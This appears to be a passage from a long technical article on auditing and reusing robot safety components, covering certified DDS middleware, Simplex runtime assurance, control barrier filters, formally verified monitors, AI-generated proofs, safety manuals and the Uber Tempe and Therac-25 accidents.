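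The black channel avoids most of that work because the safety devices at both ends do all the checking. But the channel only carries the decision. A developer who uses a camera and a trained model on the ROS computer to make the decision still has to justify all the software it depends on.

### Certifying parts of the stack

The other route is to certify the software underneath ROS. ROS 2 nodes normally exchange messages through DDS, a standard for distributing data between programs. eProsima sells a version called Safe DDS and has announced that release 3.0 is certified to ASIL D, the highest level of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The company says Safe DDS works with ROS 2 and suggests that teams prototype on its ordinary Fast DDS and switch to Safe DDS for production.

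The certificate covers the messaging software but not ROS 2's own libraries, the operating system, the processor or the nodes that a robot maker writes. The company calls the transport that sends messages over UDP, a common internet protocol, "ASIL-D–certified". It doesn't say the same of the new transport that uses Ethernet directly, so a buyer who needs that transport should check the certificate.

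A car certificate also doesn't give a warehouse robot a Performance Level. Hauke and colleagues explain how to combine parts rated under ISO 13849 with parts rated under the related IEC standards, which use Safety Integrity Levels and failure rates. An ASIL is neither of these IEC measures nor a Performance Level, so the robot maker would need a further argument that Safe DDS suits its safety function. FSoE is easier to include because it supports Safety Integrity Level 3, which Bednarczyk and Doisy equate roughly with Performance Level e. That rating, too, covers only the transmission of safety data, not the robot.

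Safe DDS can still save a team a good deal of work. A small safety program on a microcontroller could use it to exchange data with ROS 2 nodes, and the team wouldn't have to produce the certification evidence for the messaging code. eProsima cites the RealSense D555, an industrial depth camera, as a product that already uses Safe DDS. Using certified messaging software doesn't make the camera a safety sensor.

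New releases also need to be recertified. eProsima had Safe DDS certified again when it moved from version 2.0 to 3.0. Anyone who certified a version of ROS 2 would have to do the same at each significant update, and ROS 2 has much more code, which volunteers and companies change constantly. The practical answer is to certify a frozen fork, but every later fix to it would need a new assessment.

### Who can change the settings?

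Anyone with access to a ROS robot's files can shorten a Collision Monitor zone in a text editor. Safety-rated devices make such changes harder. The template for specifying a safety function in Hauke and colleagues' 2019 guide includes protected access to safety settings, with measures against tampering and unauthorised operation, such as a key switch or a code.

Using separate tools also helps protect the safety logic from changes to ROS. According to ICube Robotics, integrators write the safety logic for FSoE devices in the manufacturer's own software, such as Beckhoff's TwinSAFE, and may set device addresses with small switches on the hardware. The logic then runs on the safety device, so a developer can replace the whole ROS installation without changing it.

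Many safety devices also calculate a checksum over their settings. If someone recorded the checksum when the robot went into service, an inspector can compare it with the current one to see whether anyone has changed the settings since. The comparison doesn't show whether a change was sensible.

None of this stops the integrator, who needs the password to configure the device. Zone sizes depend on the vehicle's load and brakes, and speed limits depend on the site, so the device's maker can't set them in advance. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, reflects this by addressing one part to the robot's maker and the other to the integrator who builds it into a working installation. The integrator can enlarge or shorten a zone, lengthen a watchdog timeout or delete a rule, and should then revalidate the affected safety functions. Because few people have the password,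 accidental changes are unlikely and deliberate ones are easier to trace.

Mistakes on the safety-rated side are also harder to correct. Bednarczyk and Doisy warn that adding functional safety late in a project means new wiring, a new architecture and another certification. A team that starts with only the Collision Monitor and plans to add a rated controller before the first sale may have to redesign the robot.

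### When cutting the power is dangerous

Everything so far depends on a robot being harmless without power. This is true of a wheeled vehicle with good brakes, and designers can make it true of many other machines. For example, Hauke and colleagues describe a paper-cutting guillotine whose springs lift the blade if the power fails. Where gravity can move a machine part, as on a vertical axis, they call for additional measures such as a mechanical brake.

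A humanoid robot that balances on two legs stays upright because its motors make constant small corrections, so it falls if the safety controller applies Safe Torque Off. Brakes in the joints would stop the knees from folding, but the robot could still tip over with its joints locked.

The fall can be worse than the collision that the stop was meant to prevent. Suppose a humanoid weighs 70 kg and its centre of mass drops from 0.9 m to 0.2 m above the floor. The fall releases about 480 joules:

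70 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.7 m ≈ 480 J

At full speed, the 300 kg warehouse vehicle has about 340 joules of kinetic energy. If the humanoid's legs gave way completely, it would fall 0.7 m in about 0.4 s, leaving a person beside it hardly any time to move.

Safe Stop 1 looks more suitable, since the robot could sit or kneel before the power goes off. Safe Stop 2 brings the motors to a standstill and keeps them powered, but holding every joint still doesn't necessarily keep the robot balanced. Sitting down safely also requires working balance control, which is usually part of the software that makes the robot walk. If that software caused the emergency, the safety controller can't rely on it for a gentle stop.

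The developer could move balance control to the safety-rated controller, but balancing is far more complex than cutting a motor's power and much harder to certify. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

Until a robot has a balance controller that an assessor will accept, keeping people at a distance protects them better. A humanoid 1.7 m tall can hit someone 1.7 m away when it falls. If it needs 2 s to sit down and a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the person covers 3.2 m in that time. A safety-rated scanner would therefore have to trigger the stop when the person is 4.9 m away, even if the robot is standing still. The robot would still depend on its ordinary software to sit down, but if that software failed during those 2 s, the robot would fall where nobody could be standing.

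## Can a separate safety component be audited on its own?

An auditor can check a separate safety component on its own if its protection doesn't depend on the code it supervises. The best-known example is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a simple backup before the robot gets into danger. If the monitor always switches in time and the backup is always safe, bugs in the complex controller can't cause an accident. The auditor then has to verify only the monitor and the backup, which are much smaller than the controller.

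The complex controller can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. The pilot is the complex controller and does not have to be verified. The backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

### Why the complex controller needs no proof

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) sets out exact conditions for robots. The programmer first defines a safe region, the set of positions and speeds that the robot must never leave. The monitor runs at a fixed interval, Δ. While the complex controller is in control, the monitor checks whether any command could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ, and switches to the backup if one could. The check covers two intervals so that the backup runs at least once before the robot can leave the region.

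For the warehouse vehicle from the earlier sections, the safe region contains every combination of speed and distance from which the vehicle can still brake before a wall. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, it needs about 1.1 m to stop. If Δ is 0.1 s, it can cover another 0.3 m in two intervals, so the monitor has to switch about 1.4 m from the wall. If Δ is 0.5 s, the switching distance grows to 2.6 m.

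The guarantee has three main conditions:

- The monitor runs every Δ, and the backup runs at least as often.
- If the backup takes over inside the safe region, it keeps the robot there indefinitely.
- The monitor returns control only in a smaller region, from which no command could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ.

The proof shows that the robot stays safe from one check to the next. While the complex controller is in charge, the last check has ruled out every command that could cause harm before the next check. While the backup is in charge, the second condition keeps the robot safe. The extra interval in the calculation covers the switch between them. The proof doesn't refer to the complex controller's code, so the auditor needs to know only which commands that controller can send.

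The backup usually reduces performance somewhat. In one of Desai and colleagues' tests, a drone took 10 s to fly between four points with only the fast controller, which could let it hit obstacles. It took 24 s with only the backup and 14 s with the full Simplex design.

A backup with a small verified region has to take over more often than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address this by calculating the region while the robot runs and choosing between several backups. Their mobile robot stayed safe when they injected faults. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation, so an auditor can concentrate on those checks. In one of their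 case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally give unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably don't collide.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex monitor replaces the whole command. A safety filter can instead choose, from all the commands that keep the robot safe, the one closest to the request. To do so, it needs a function h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit, which engineers call a control barrier function. For a robot driving straight at a wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus a safety margin. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

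choose the speed v that minimises (v − v_requested)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining room. At the margin, h is zero, so the condition doesn't allow h to fall further.

Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from the wall, the margin is 0.5 m and α is 1 per second. Then h is 1.0 m. Driving at speed v reduces h by v metres every second, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes:

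−v ≥ −1 × 1.0, so v ≤ 1.0 m/s

The filter reduces a planner request of 1.5 m/s to 1.0 m/s but leaves a request of 0.8 m/s unchanged. When h falls to 0.5 m, the limit is 0.5 m/s, and in theory the robot never crosses the margin. The approach zone in Nav2's Collision Monitor follows almost the same rule. Its limit, the remaining distance divided by 2 s, corresponds to an α of 0.5 per second and no margin.

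An auditor can check this calculation in minutes, but it assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If the warehouse vehicle were already moving at 1.5 m/s, it would need 1.1 m to stop and would end up about 0.4 m from the wall, inside the margin. The vehicle can follow the rule from full speed only if α is at most 0.67 per second. At that value, the filter starts slowing the vehicle 2.75 m from the wall.

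The calculation also assumes the wall doesn't move. If a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s, h falls by 1.6 m every second even while the robot stands still. With 1.0 m left, the filter would have to make the robot reverse at 0.6 m/s. If a shelf behind the robot blocks it from reversing, no command is safe.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The Simplex proof and the filter calculation both show that the robot stays safe if certain conditions hold, and those conditions cover far more than the component's own code.

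| Assumption | How it can fail on the warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|
| The sensors detect every obstacle and measure its distance correctly | A scanner that reads 10 cm too far lets the vehicle 10 cm into the margin |
| The readings are fresh | At 1.5 m/s, a reading 0.3 s old overstates the distance by 45 cm |
| The monitor and backup run on time | The computer is busy processing camera images |
| The brakes work as well as the model assumes | On a wet floor, half the usual braking doubles the stopping distance to 2.25 m |
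| Obstacles move no faster than the model allows | Someone runs out from behind a shelf |
| The robot starts in the safe region | Someone switches it on with a pallet against its bumper |
| Every command passes through the check | The planner also publishes directly to the motors' topic |
| The backup ends in a safe state | The vehicle stops in front of a fire exit |
| The running program matches the verified one | An integrator has changed a setting, or the compiler has a bug |

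An auditor can't answer most of these questions from the source code. The code contains the assumed braking rate, for instance, but somebody has to measure the real one with the vehicle fully loaded, on the floor where it will drive. Desai and colleagues simplified their drone study by assuming that all obstacles were fixed and known in advance, that there was no wind, and that the drone's position estimate was accurate within known bounds.

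### A correct switch and 34 crashes

Desai and colleagues then stress-tested the design in simulation, where a drone flew about 1,500 km in 104 hours between randomly chosen points. The complex controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time, and a backup took over 109 times, avoiding a potential failure each time.

The drone also crashed 34 times. In every case the monitor had switched correctly, but the computer didn't run the backup soon enough. If these crashes came on top of the 109 successes, the backup failed in 24% of takeovers, and the drone crashed about once every three hours. The crashes don't contradict the theorem, because its first condition, about timing, didn't hold. An auditor who had read only the monitor and the backup could have approved both. The team had used an ordinary operating system's timers. They believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes,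 but they hadn't tested one.

Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) brought the framework to ROS in *SOTER on ROS*, with a reusable core to which programmers attach their own controllers and monitors. They tested it in simulation on a drone in a walled area and on two small wheeled robots. They report no crash counts, so the work shows that the design runs on ROS but not how often it fails.

The wheeled robots had three monitors, for collisions, leaving the permitted area and low battery. If two of them detect a problem at once, the software has to choose one backup. Shivakumar and colleagues ranked them by hand, with collisions first and the battery last. Desai and colleagues' proof for combinations of modules requires each module to control different outputs, so it doesn't cover three monitors that steer the same robot. A drone that keeps giving way to others could run out of power in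 the air even though each monitor is correct when audited alone.

### Monitors generated from written requirements

Auditors also need to know what a monitor is supposed to check. NASA's tools let them start from a written requirement instead of code. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes how the tools fit together for ICAROUS, NASA software for autonomous aircraft. An engineer writes the requirement in FRETISH, a restricted form of English in which each sentence has one exact meaning. Ogma translates the requirement into a monitor in Copilot, a language for checking data streams, and Copilot's compiler turns the monitor into C.

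A mistake in translating a readable requirement into code would make the requirement a misleading guide to what the code does. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) therefore presents CopilotVerifier, which proves that the generated C code behaves as the Copilot monitor specifies. NASA's Langley Research Center flew drones with monitors verified in this way, which warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof didn't establish that the monitors wouldn't crash or that they would use limited time and memory. The evidence for those properties came from randomised tests.

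Ogma can also produce monitors for ROS 2. According to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), the monitor calls a handler function when the robot violates a requirement, and the user has to write that function. The handler might stop the robot, record a message or do nothing. An auditor who has checked that the generated monitor detects the problem still has to read the handler to find out what happens next.

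The auditor also has to find out which version of the safety component is on the robot. On ICAROUS, requirements for a new flight mean generating new monitors and installing them on the aircraft before take-off.

### Isolating the component from the rest of the vehicle

A proof about a safety component is worth little if another program can overwrite the component's memory. DARPA, the US military's research agency, worked on this problem in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). *DARPA's HACMS Program* (Fisher) reports that researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the company's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. *SMACCM* (Trustworthy Systems) adds that a ground team used the same approach on a small robot and an autonomous heavy truck.

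Much of this work relied on seL4, a small operating system kernel. A kernel controls which memory and connections each program may use. If the kernel enforces these limits correctly, a bug in the camera software can't change the flight controller's data, so an auditor of the flight controller can rule that out without reading the camera software. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification.

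The programme hired a "red team" of professional attackers and gave them the design documents and source code. At the start, they could take over the vehicles remotely, according to DARPA (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how attackers used a quadcopter's camera to break into its conventional software, overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link and flew it to their own base. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference failed to break into the HACMS version.

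HACMS tested resistance to attack, so its results are weak evidence of how often such a vehicle would hit something. Memory isolation would not have prevented the 34 simulated drone crashes, because those backups lacked processor time, but it does remove a large group of possible faults from the audit. Nav2 lacks this isolation by default because the Collision Monitor runs in the same process as the path-following code and therefore shares its memory.

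### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, few robot companies could have afforded to prove their software correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the original verification of the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years.

AI has sharply reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Nobody has to read them, because a small program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every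 step is valid. As Kleppmann pointed out in *Prediction* (2025), it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, since the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again.

The team started from fuzz tests, programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries, while the proofs cover every input up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions:

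- The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library, and inputs under 64 MB.
- For these inputs, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code).
- Each program has a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor, and runs on a mathematical model of Linux.

Claude also patched bugs it found, so some proofs apply to the corrected code. The proofs don't rule out other kinds of bugs in the libraries.

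A similar proof for a robot's collision monitor would rule out memory errors as a cause of the monitor crashing while the robot is moving. It wouldn't show that the robot stops in time, because a stop zone can be too short without causing a memory error. These proofs also don't cover multithreading or network communication, and ROS nodes usually use both.

Other teams have proved more specific properties. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove that the code of the Signal messaging protocol provides the intended secrecy and authentication. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. An auditor can therefore concentrate on those 26,000 lines. A robot maker could in principle aim for a similar proof, such as one showing that the monitor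 never passes on a speed above the limit for its zone.

Those trusted lines have to describe the right property. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, warn that a proof can be valid but prove the wrong property. They cite a benchmark in which AI models wrote specifications of real systems with almost perfect syntax, but the specifications scored only about 46% for agreement with the code. In another study, an AI agent produced formal statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but captured the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time.

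For example, someone could prove that the Humble version of Nav2's Collision Monitor stops the robot whenever enough laser points fall inside the stop zone. The proof would be valid, but the robot would keep driving if the scanner failed, because the specification doesn't cover missing data.

Testing is also useful after a proof, because the compiler and hardware may not behave as the proof assumes. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Its developers still ran it on about 64 million altered inputs, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory.

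### Can every part be correct and the robot still be dangerous?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who work with it. Accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The probable cause was a brief false touchdown signal from the leg sensors when the legs jolted as they unfolded. The software responded as programmed and shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air.

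The same thing can happen in a warehouse. The monitor stops the vehicle for a pedestrian, as it should, just behind a blind corner. A forklift driver comes round the corner, swerves to avoid the vehicle and hits the pedestrian. An audit of the monitor would find nothing wrong, and making the monitor more reliable wouldn't help.

Supporters of component proofs can accept all this and still argue that a proof leaves less to check. If the monitor provably sends a stop command whenever a reading falls in the stop zone, the safety team can spend its time on the scanner, the brakes and the traffic rules. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) turns this argument into a method. Each component has a contract that lists what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees. The monitor's contract might assume that laser readings are at most 0.2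 s old, and someone must then show that the scanner and its driver guarantee this. Together, the guarantees must imply the safety rule for the whole system.

Contracts could have helped with the lander, because an engineer could have compared the assumption "The touchdown signal occurs only on the ground" with tests of the legs. They help much less with the forklift, because its driver has no contract with the robot and the robot's developers may never have considered the situation. Leveson's objection therefore shows that a correct safety component isn't enough to conclude that a robot is safe. The component audit is still worth doing, because it reduces the work needed for the wider analysis.

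### Reading a planner or sampling a model

If the safety behaviour is part of a planner, the auditor has to trace every way the code can produce a speed command. In Nav2 this includes the costmap, the path-following algorithm and the recovery movements the robot tries when it gets stuck. A change to any of them can affect safety, so a new version may need another full review. Proofs that take less work to produce help here too, and they may narrow the advantage of modular safety. But a proof that the planner never chooses a path through an obstacle on its map would also need to cover how obstacles get onto the map, which involves much more code than a separate monitor contains.

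With a trained model, auditors mostly have to rely on sampling. They run the robot through many situations and count the failures. If they see none in n hours of representative testing, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per hour. To reach the upper limit for Performance Level d, one dangerous failure in a million hours, they would need:

3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3,000,000 hours, or about 340 years

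A fleet of 100 robots would have to run for almost three and a half years without a failure. If the developer retrained the model, the old result would no longer apply directly. Simulation is faster, and it lets testers search for difficult scenes instead of waiting for them, but the result depends on how well the simulated scenes represent the real warehouse.

Some separate components have the same problem. If a guardrail uses a trained model to recognise people in camera images, an auditor can verify the code that stops the robot but can only test the recognition on a sample of images. Tests of the complete robot also have an advantage over any component audit, since they can reveal bad interactions that nobody put in a specification. In a drone test, for example, backups were late, which Desai and colleagues' proof had assumed would not happen.

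### What the auditor can sign

An auditor with the source code for Nav2's Collision Monitor and one robot's configuration could establish how the monitor responds to any given command and set of sensor readings. The auditor could report the highest speed the monitor allows in each zone, what it does when a sensor stops sending data, and which settings or service calls turn a check off. A formal proof could extend these findings from a selection of inputs to all inputs. If the auditor also had the robot's computer and operating system, they could try to establish a maximum response time.

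To show that the vehicle will stop before it hits a person, an auditor needs brake tests, measurements from the mounted scanner and a check that no command bypasses the monitor. To show that the vehicle is safe in a particular warehouse, the auditor must also analyze the people and other vehicles there. The audit report applies only to the version and settings that the auditor examined, and only while the component is switched on. For example, a report on Volvo's emergency braking would not have applied to the car that Uber was testing in Tempe, because that braking was switched off.

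## Does a safety component still work in a different system?

A safety component still works in a different system if that system meets the conditions the component's developers relied on, such as a minimum braking rate. Open-source licences make it easy to copy a component from one robot to another, but developers often don't write those conditions down.

### The same stop zone on a heavier robot

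Suppose a team writes a stop component for a small delivery robot that drives at 1.5 m/s. It takes 0.2 s from the moment an object enters the stop zone until the brakes take effect, and the brakes then slow the robot by 1.5 m/s every second. The stopping distance is the distance covered during the delay plus the braking distance:

1.5 m/s × 0.2 s + (1.5 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 1.5 m/s²) = 0.30 m + 0.75 m = 1.05 m

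The team makes the stop zone 1.2 m long, which leaves 15 cm to spare, and the robot passes its tests.

Another company copies the component and its settings to a robot that weighs twice as much but has the same brakes. The same braking force on twice the mass gives half the deceleration, 0.75 m/s²:

0.30 m + (1.5 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 0.75 m/s²) = 0.30 m + 1.50 m = 1.80 m

On the heavier robot, the component still detects a person at 1.2 m and sends the stop command on time, but the robot hits the person at about 0.95 m/s. The code hasn't changed and its unit tests would still pass. The same thing could happen on the original robot if a customer loaded it with parcels that weighed as much as the robot itself.

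The company could lengthen the stop zone to more than 1.8 m or cap the speed at just under 1.2 m/s, since the heavier robot needs exactly 1.2 m to stop from 1.2 m/s. But somebody first has to realise that the zone depends on the brakes. The original team could have told the company in one sentence that, at 1.5 m/s and with a delay of 0.2 s, a 1.2 m zone requires braking of at least 1.25 m/s².

### Safety elements out of context

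Car suppliers often face this problem because they sell the same chip or program for many different vehicles. The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 therefore lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", which is a safety-related component developed without knowing the final system. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry's association, gives microcontrollers and communication software as typical examples.

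Since the supplier doesn't have the real safety requirements, it has to assume some. For the stop component, one might be "command zero speed when an object comes within 1.2 m". The supplier also writes down assumptions of use, the conditions that the rest of the system must meet, such as the minimum braking rate. It then tests and analyses the component against the assumed requirements.

According to ZVEI, the integrator has to do the following:

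- Work out the safety requirements of the real system and check that the component's assumed requirements match them.
- Make sure that the system meets every assumption of use.
- If something doesn't match, add other safety measures or choose a different component.
- Find another way to meet any safety requirement that the component doesn't cover.
- Follow the supplier's safety manual and justify any departure from it.

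The company with the heavier robot would have found the mismatch at the second step. The speed cap would then count as an added safety measure.

A supplier may have developed a component to the highest safety level, ASIL D, but the integrator can rely on that rating only if these checks show that the real system matches the assumed one. ZVEI warns that integrators easily overlook the work these checks take when they decide to use such a component.

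A reusable component also often contains functions that a particular integrator doesn't need. The integrator can delete them for safety, but this creates a version that no other project uses, so experience from other projects no longer counts as evidence for it. ISO 26262 also accepts leaving the code in if the integrator ensures it stays inactive, for instance by checking which functions the finished program calls. Similarly, a robot maker that never wants anyone to switch off Nav2's Collision Monitor could delete the on/off service from its own fork, or keep the upstream version and use SROS2 permissions to block calls to the service.

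### What belongs in a safety manual

The safety manual passes the supplier's assumptions on to the integrator. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, requires one for every component that a supplier claims is compliant. The 61508 Association's *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that integrators typically don't know a component's design in detail, so they depend on what the manufacturer tells them.

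Microchip, a chip maker, requires integrators to fulfil all the assumptions of use in the manual for its automotive devices. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) separately lists assumptions about the environment, such as electrical characteristics and communication protocols. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual* requirements for devices that exchange safety data cover repair, replacement and timing. For example, the receiving program must run at shorter intervals than its own timeout.

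A manual for the stop component could fit on a page:

| Subject | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Safety function | Commands zero speed when an object is within 1.2 m of the robot's front edge |
| Vehicle | Top speed of 1.5 m/s and braking of at least 1.25 m/s² with the heaviest load |
| Timing | At most 0.2 s from an object entering the zone to the brakes taking effect |
| Connections | No other program may send commands to the motors |
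| Failure | Commands zero speed if the latest laser scan is more than 0.1 s old |
| Tests by the integrator | Emergency stops from top speed with the heaviest load |
| Maintenance | Repeat the tests after replacing the scanner, brakes or computer |

Ordinary open-source packages usually leave out most of these entries. Their documentation mostly covers installation, what each setting does, and an example configuration. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many robot packages state limits on braking or delay. Nav2 documents its Collision Monitor better than most, with warnings about certification and the order of speed commands. But it gives typical processing times rather than a guaranteed maximum, and the tutorial doesn't give the braking rate needed for its 0.4 m stop zone to be long enough.

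Maintainers can't know every robot that will run their code, but they can state the limits within which they tested it, even without a certificate. Some open-source developers already use the vocabulary for this. ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, includes safety elements out of context and their assumptions of use in its glossary.

Since January 2024, car developers have had separate guidance for using existing software that wasn't developed to ISO 26262. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024) has them classify the software and analyse the impact of using it. For one class, they also have to evaluate whether the software is suitable and verify how they use it. ISO says they may need safety mechanisms outside the software to detect and control its failures. This method suits open-source packages that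 weren't developed to the standard. A warehouse robot maker could also use it, but that wouldn't give the robot a Performance Level.

### Volvo's emergency braking in Uber's test car

The Volvo that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 had automatic braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. The braking worked in the original car, but it conflicted with the equipment Uber added and was off whenever Uber's system drove. The airbags and seat belt tensioners stayed active.

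Volvo and Uber gave two reasons to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Volvo also hadn't designed the brake module to decide which command had priority if both systems tried to brake. In ISO 26262 terms, Uber's system broke the assumptions of use that no other radar on the car used those frequencies and that no other automated system commanded the brakes.

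Uber's own system was a poor replacement. According to the NTSB's final report, it could brake at up to 7 m/s², but in an emergency it first waited one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. It then braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

The timeline below combines Uber's recorded data with Volvo's later simulation of what its own system would have done.

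| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Uber's system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 2.5 | Volvo's system would have warned the driver |
| 1.4 | Volvo's system would have started emergency braking |
| 1.2 | Uber's system recognises an emergency and holds back |
| 0.2 | Uber's system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Volvo simulated the crash with automatic braking and no reaction from the driver, using 20 variations of her walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 simulations because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its path, and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

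These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, although the crash happened at night. The car was also travelling at 43 to 44 mph when braking would have begun, at or just above the 43 mph limit that Volvo gave for avoiding or softening collisions with pedestrians. But a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the general conclusion. It used the same model of car at the same speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

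The NTSB concluded that Uber switched off Volvo's systems without replacing all their capabilities, which "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and increased the risk of testing on public roads. The probable cause it named was instead the failure of another layer of protection, the operator, who was distracted by a phone and not watching the road.

Both technical conflicts could be solved. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on while Uber's system drove. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and, according to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, had worked with Volvo on which system gets priority in which circumstances. Uber's software was proprietary, but open-source integrators can run into the same conflicts. Open code would not have solved either one, because the fixes required a change to the radars and an agreement about the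 brakes.

### Which command should win?

On a ROS robot, two nodes that each work correctly in their own tests can easily end up sending conflicting commands to the same motors. If a planner publishes 1.5 m/s to `cmd_vel` and a safety node publishes zero to the same topic, a simple motor driver follows whichever message arrived last. With both nodes publishing 20 times a second, the driver would switch between the two speeds every few hundredths of a second.

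If every safety component only reduces speed, the integrator can use the lowest speed requested or allowed. For example, if the planner requests 1.5 m/s, one component allows 0.6 m/s and another allows 0.3 m/s, the robot drives at 0.3 m/s regardless of the components' order. Integrators can therefore add another speed limiter without redesigning the others.

Averaging the commands of two safety components doesn't work for steering. If one steers left around a pallet and the other steers right, the average sends the robot straight into it. The integrator has to put one component in charge or define which has priority in each situation. The integrator also has to define when the other component gets control back, or the robot may swing from side to side.

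Letting the stronger braking command win also makes the car brake for both systems' false alarms. If each system braked unnecessarily once every 1,000 km, the car would do so about twice in that distance. Unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions, which were already common for Uber's test cars. Another vehicle hit the test car from behind in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode before the Tempe crash, though the NTSB doesn't report how many followed unnecessary braking. A priority rule therefore needs testing for false alarms as well as missed stops.

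### Therac-25: old software without the old interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had accidents after its makers reused old software in it and left out safety components that had protected patients from the software's faults. Uber, by contrast, left a safety component out of a system with new driving software.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the Therac-25's software to two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both added a computer to older machines that hospitals had used without one. The computer only made the machines more convenient, and they kept the hardware interlocks that block the beam if something is wrong. For the Therac-25, the Canadian manufacturer AECL reused code from both machines but decided not to duplicate all the interlocks, relying more on software to keep patients safe. The Therac-25 gave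 massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987.

Two of the overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. In the first, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. One part of the program had already read the "x" and didn't check again, while another part positioned the equipment for electrons. The software apparently had no check for this mismatch, and the screen showed that the beam was ready. The patient should have received 180 rads. Simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000, and he died five months later. The same error killed another patient, who was treated three weeks after the first.

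The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when a new class of students began practising on it. After hearing about the Therac-25, the physicist Frank Borger eventually found that the students were triggering the error by editing the settings in unusual ways. Leveson and Turner explain that the error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on.

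The Therac-20's safety record therefore reflected the software and the interlocks together, so AECL could not treat it as evidence for the software alone. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know until after the accidents that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification.

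Leveson and Turner warn against attributing such accidents to a single cause. Besides the missing interlocks, they describe poor software engineering and a manufacturer that repeatedly told hospitals an overdose was impossible. But the comparison between the two machines is unusually clear, because the same error had such different results. When AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987, the changes included hardware safeguards against software errors.

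Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that software is safer because many people have used it, and suggest that a simple rewrite may often be safer. Wide use is indeed poor evidence about a fault that another layer usually hides. But as a general rule for open-source robots, their view goes a little too far, because thousands of users are likely to find a bug that crashes every robot, and a rewrite would introduce bugs of its own.

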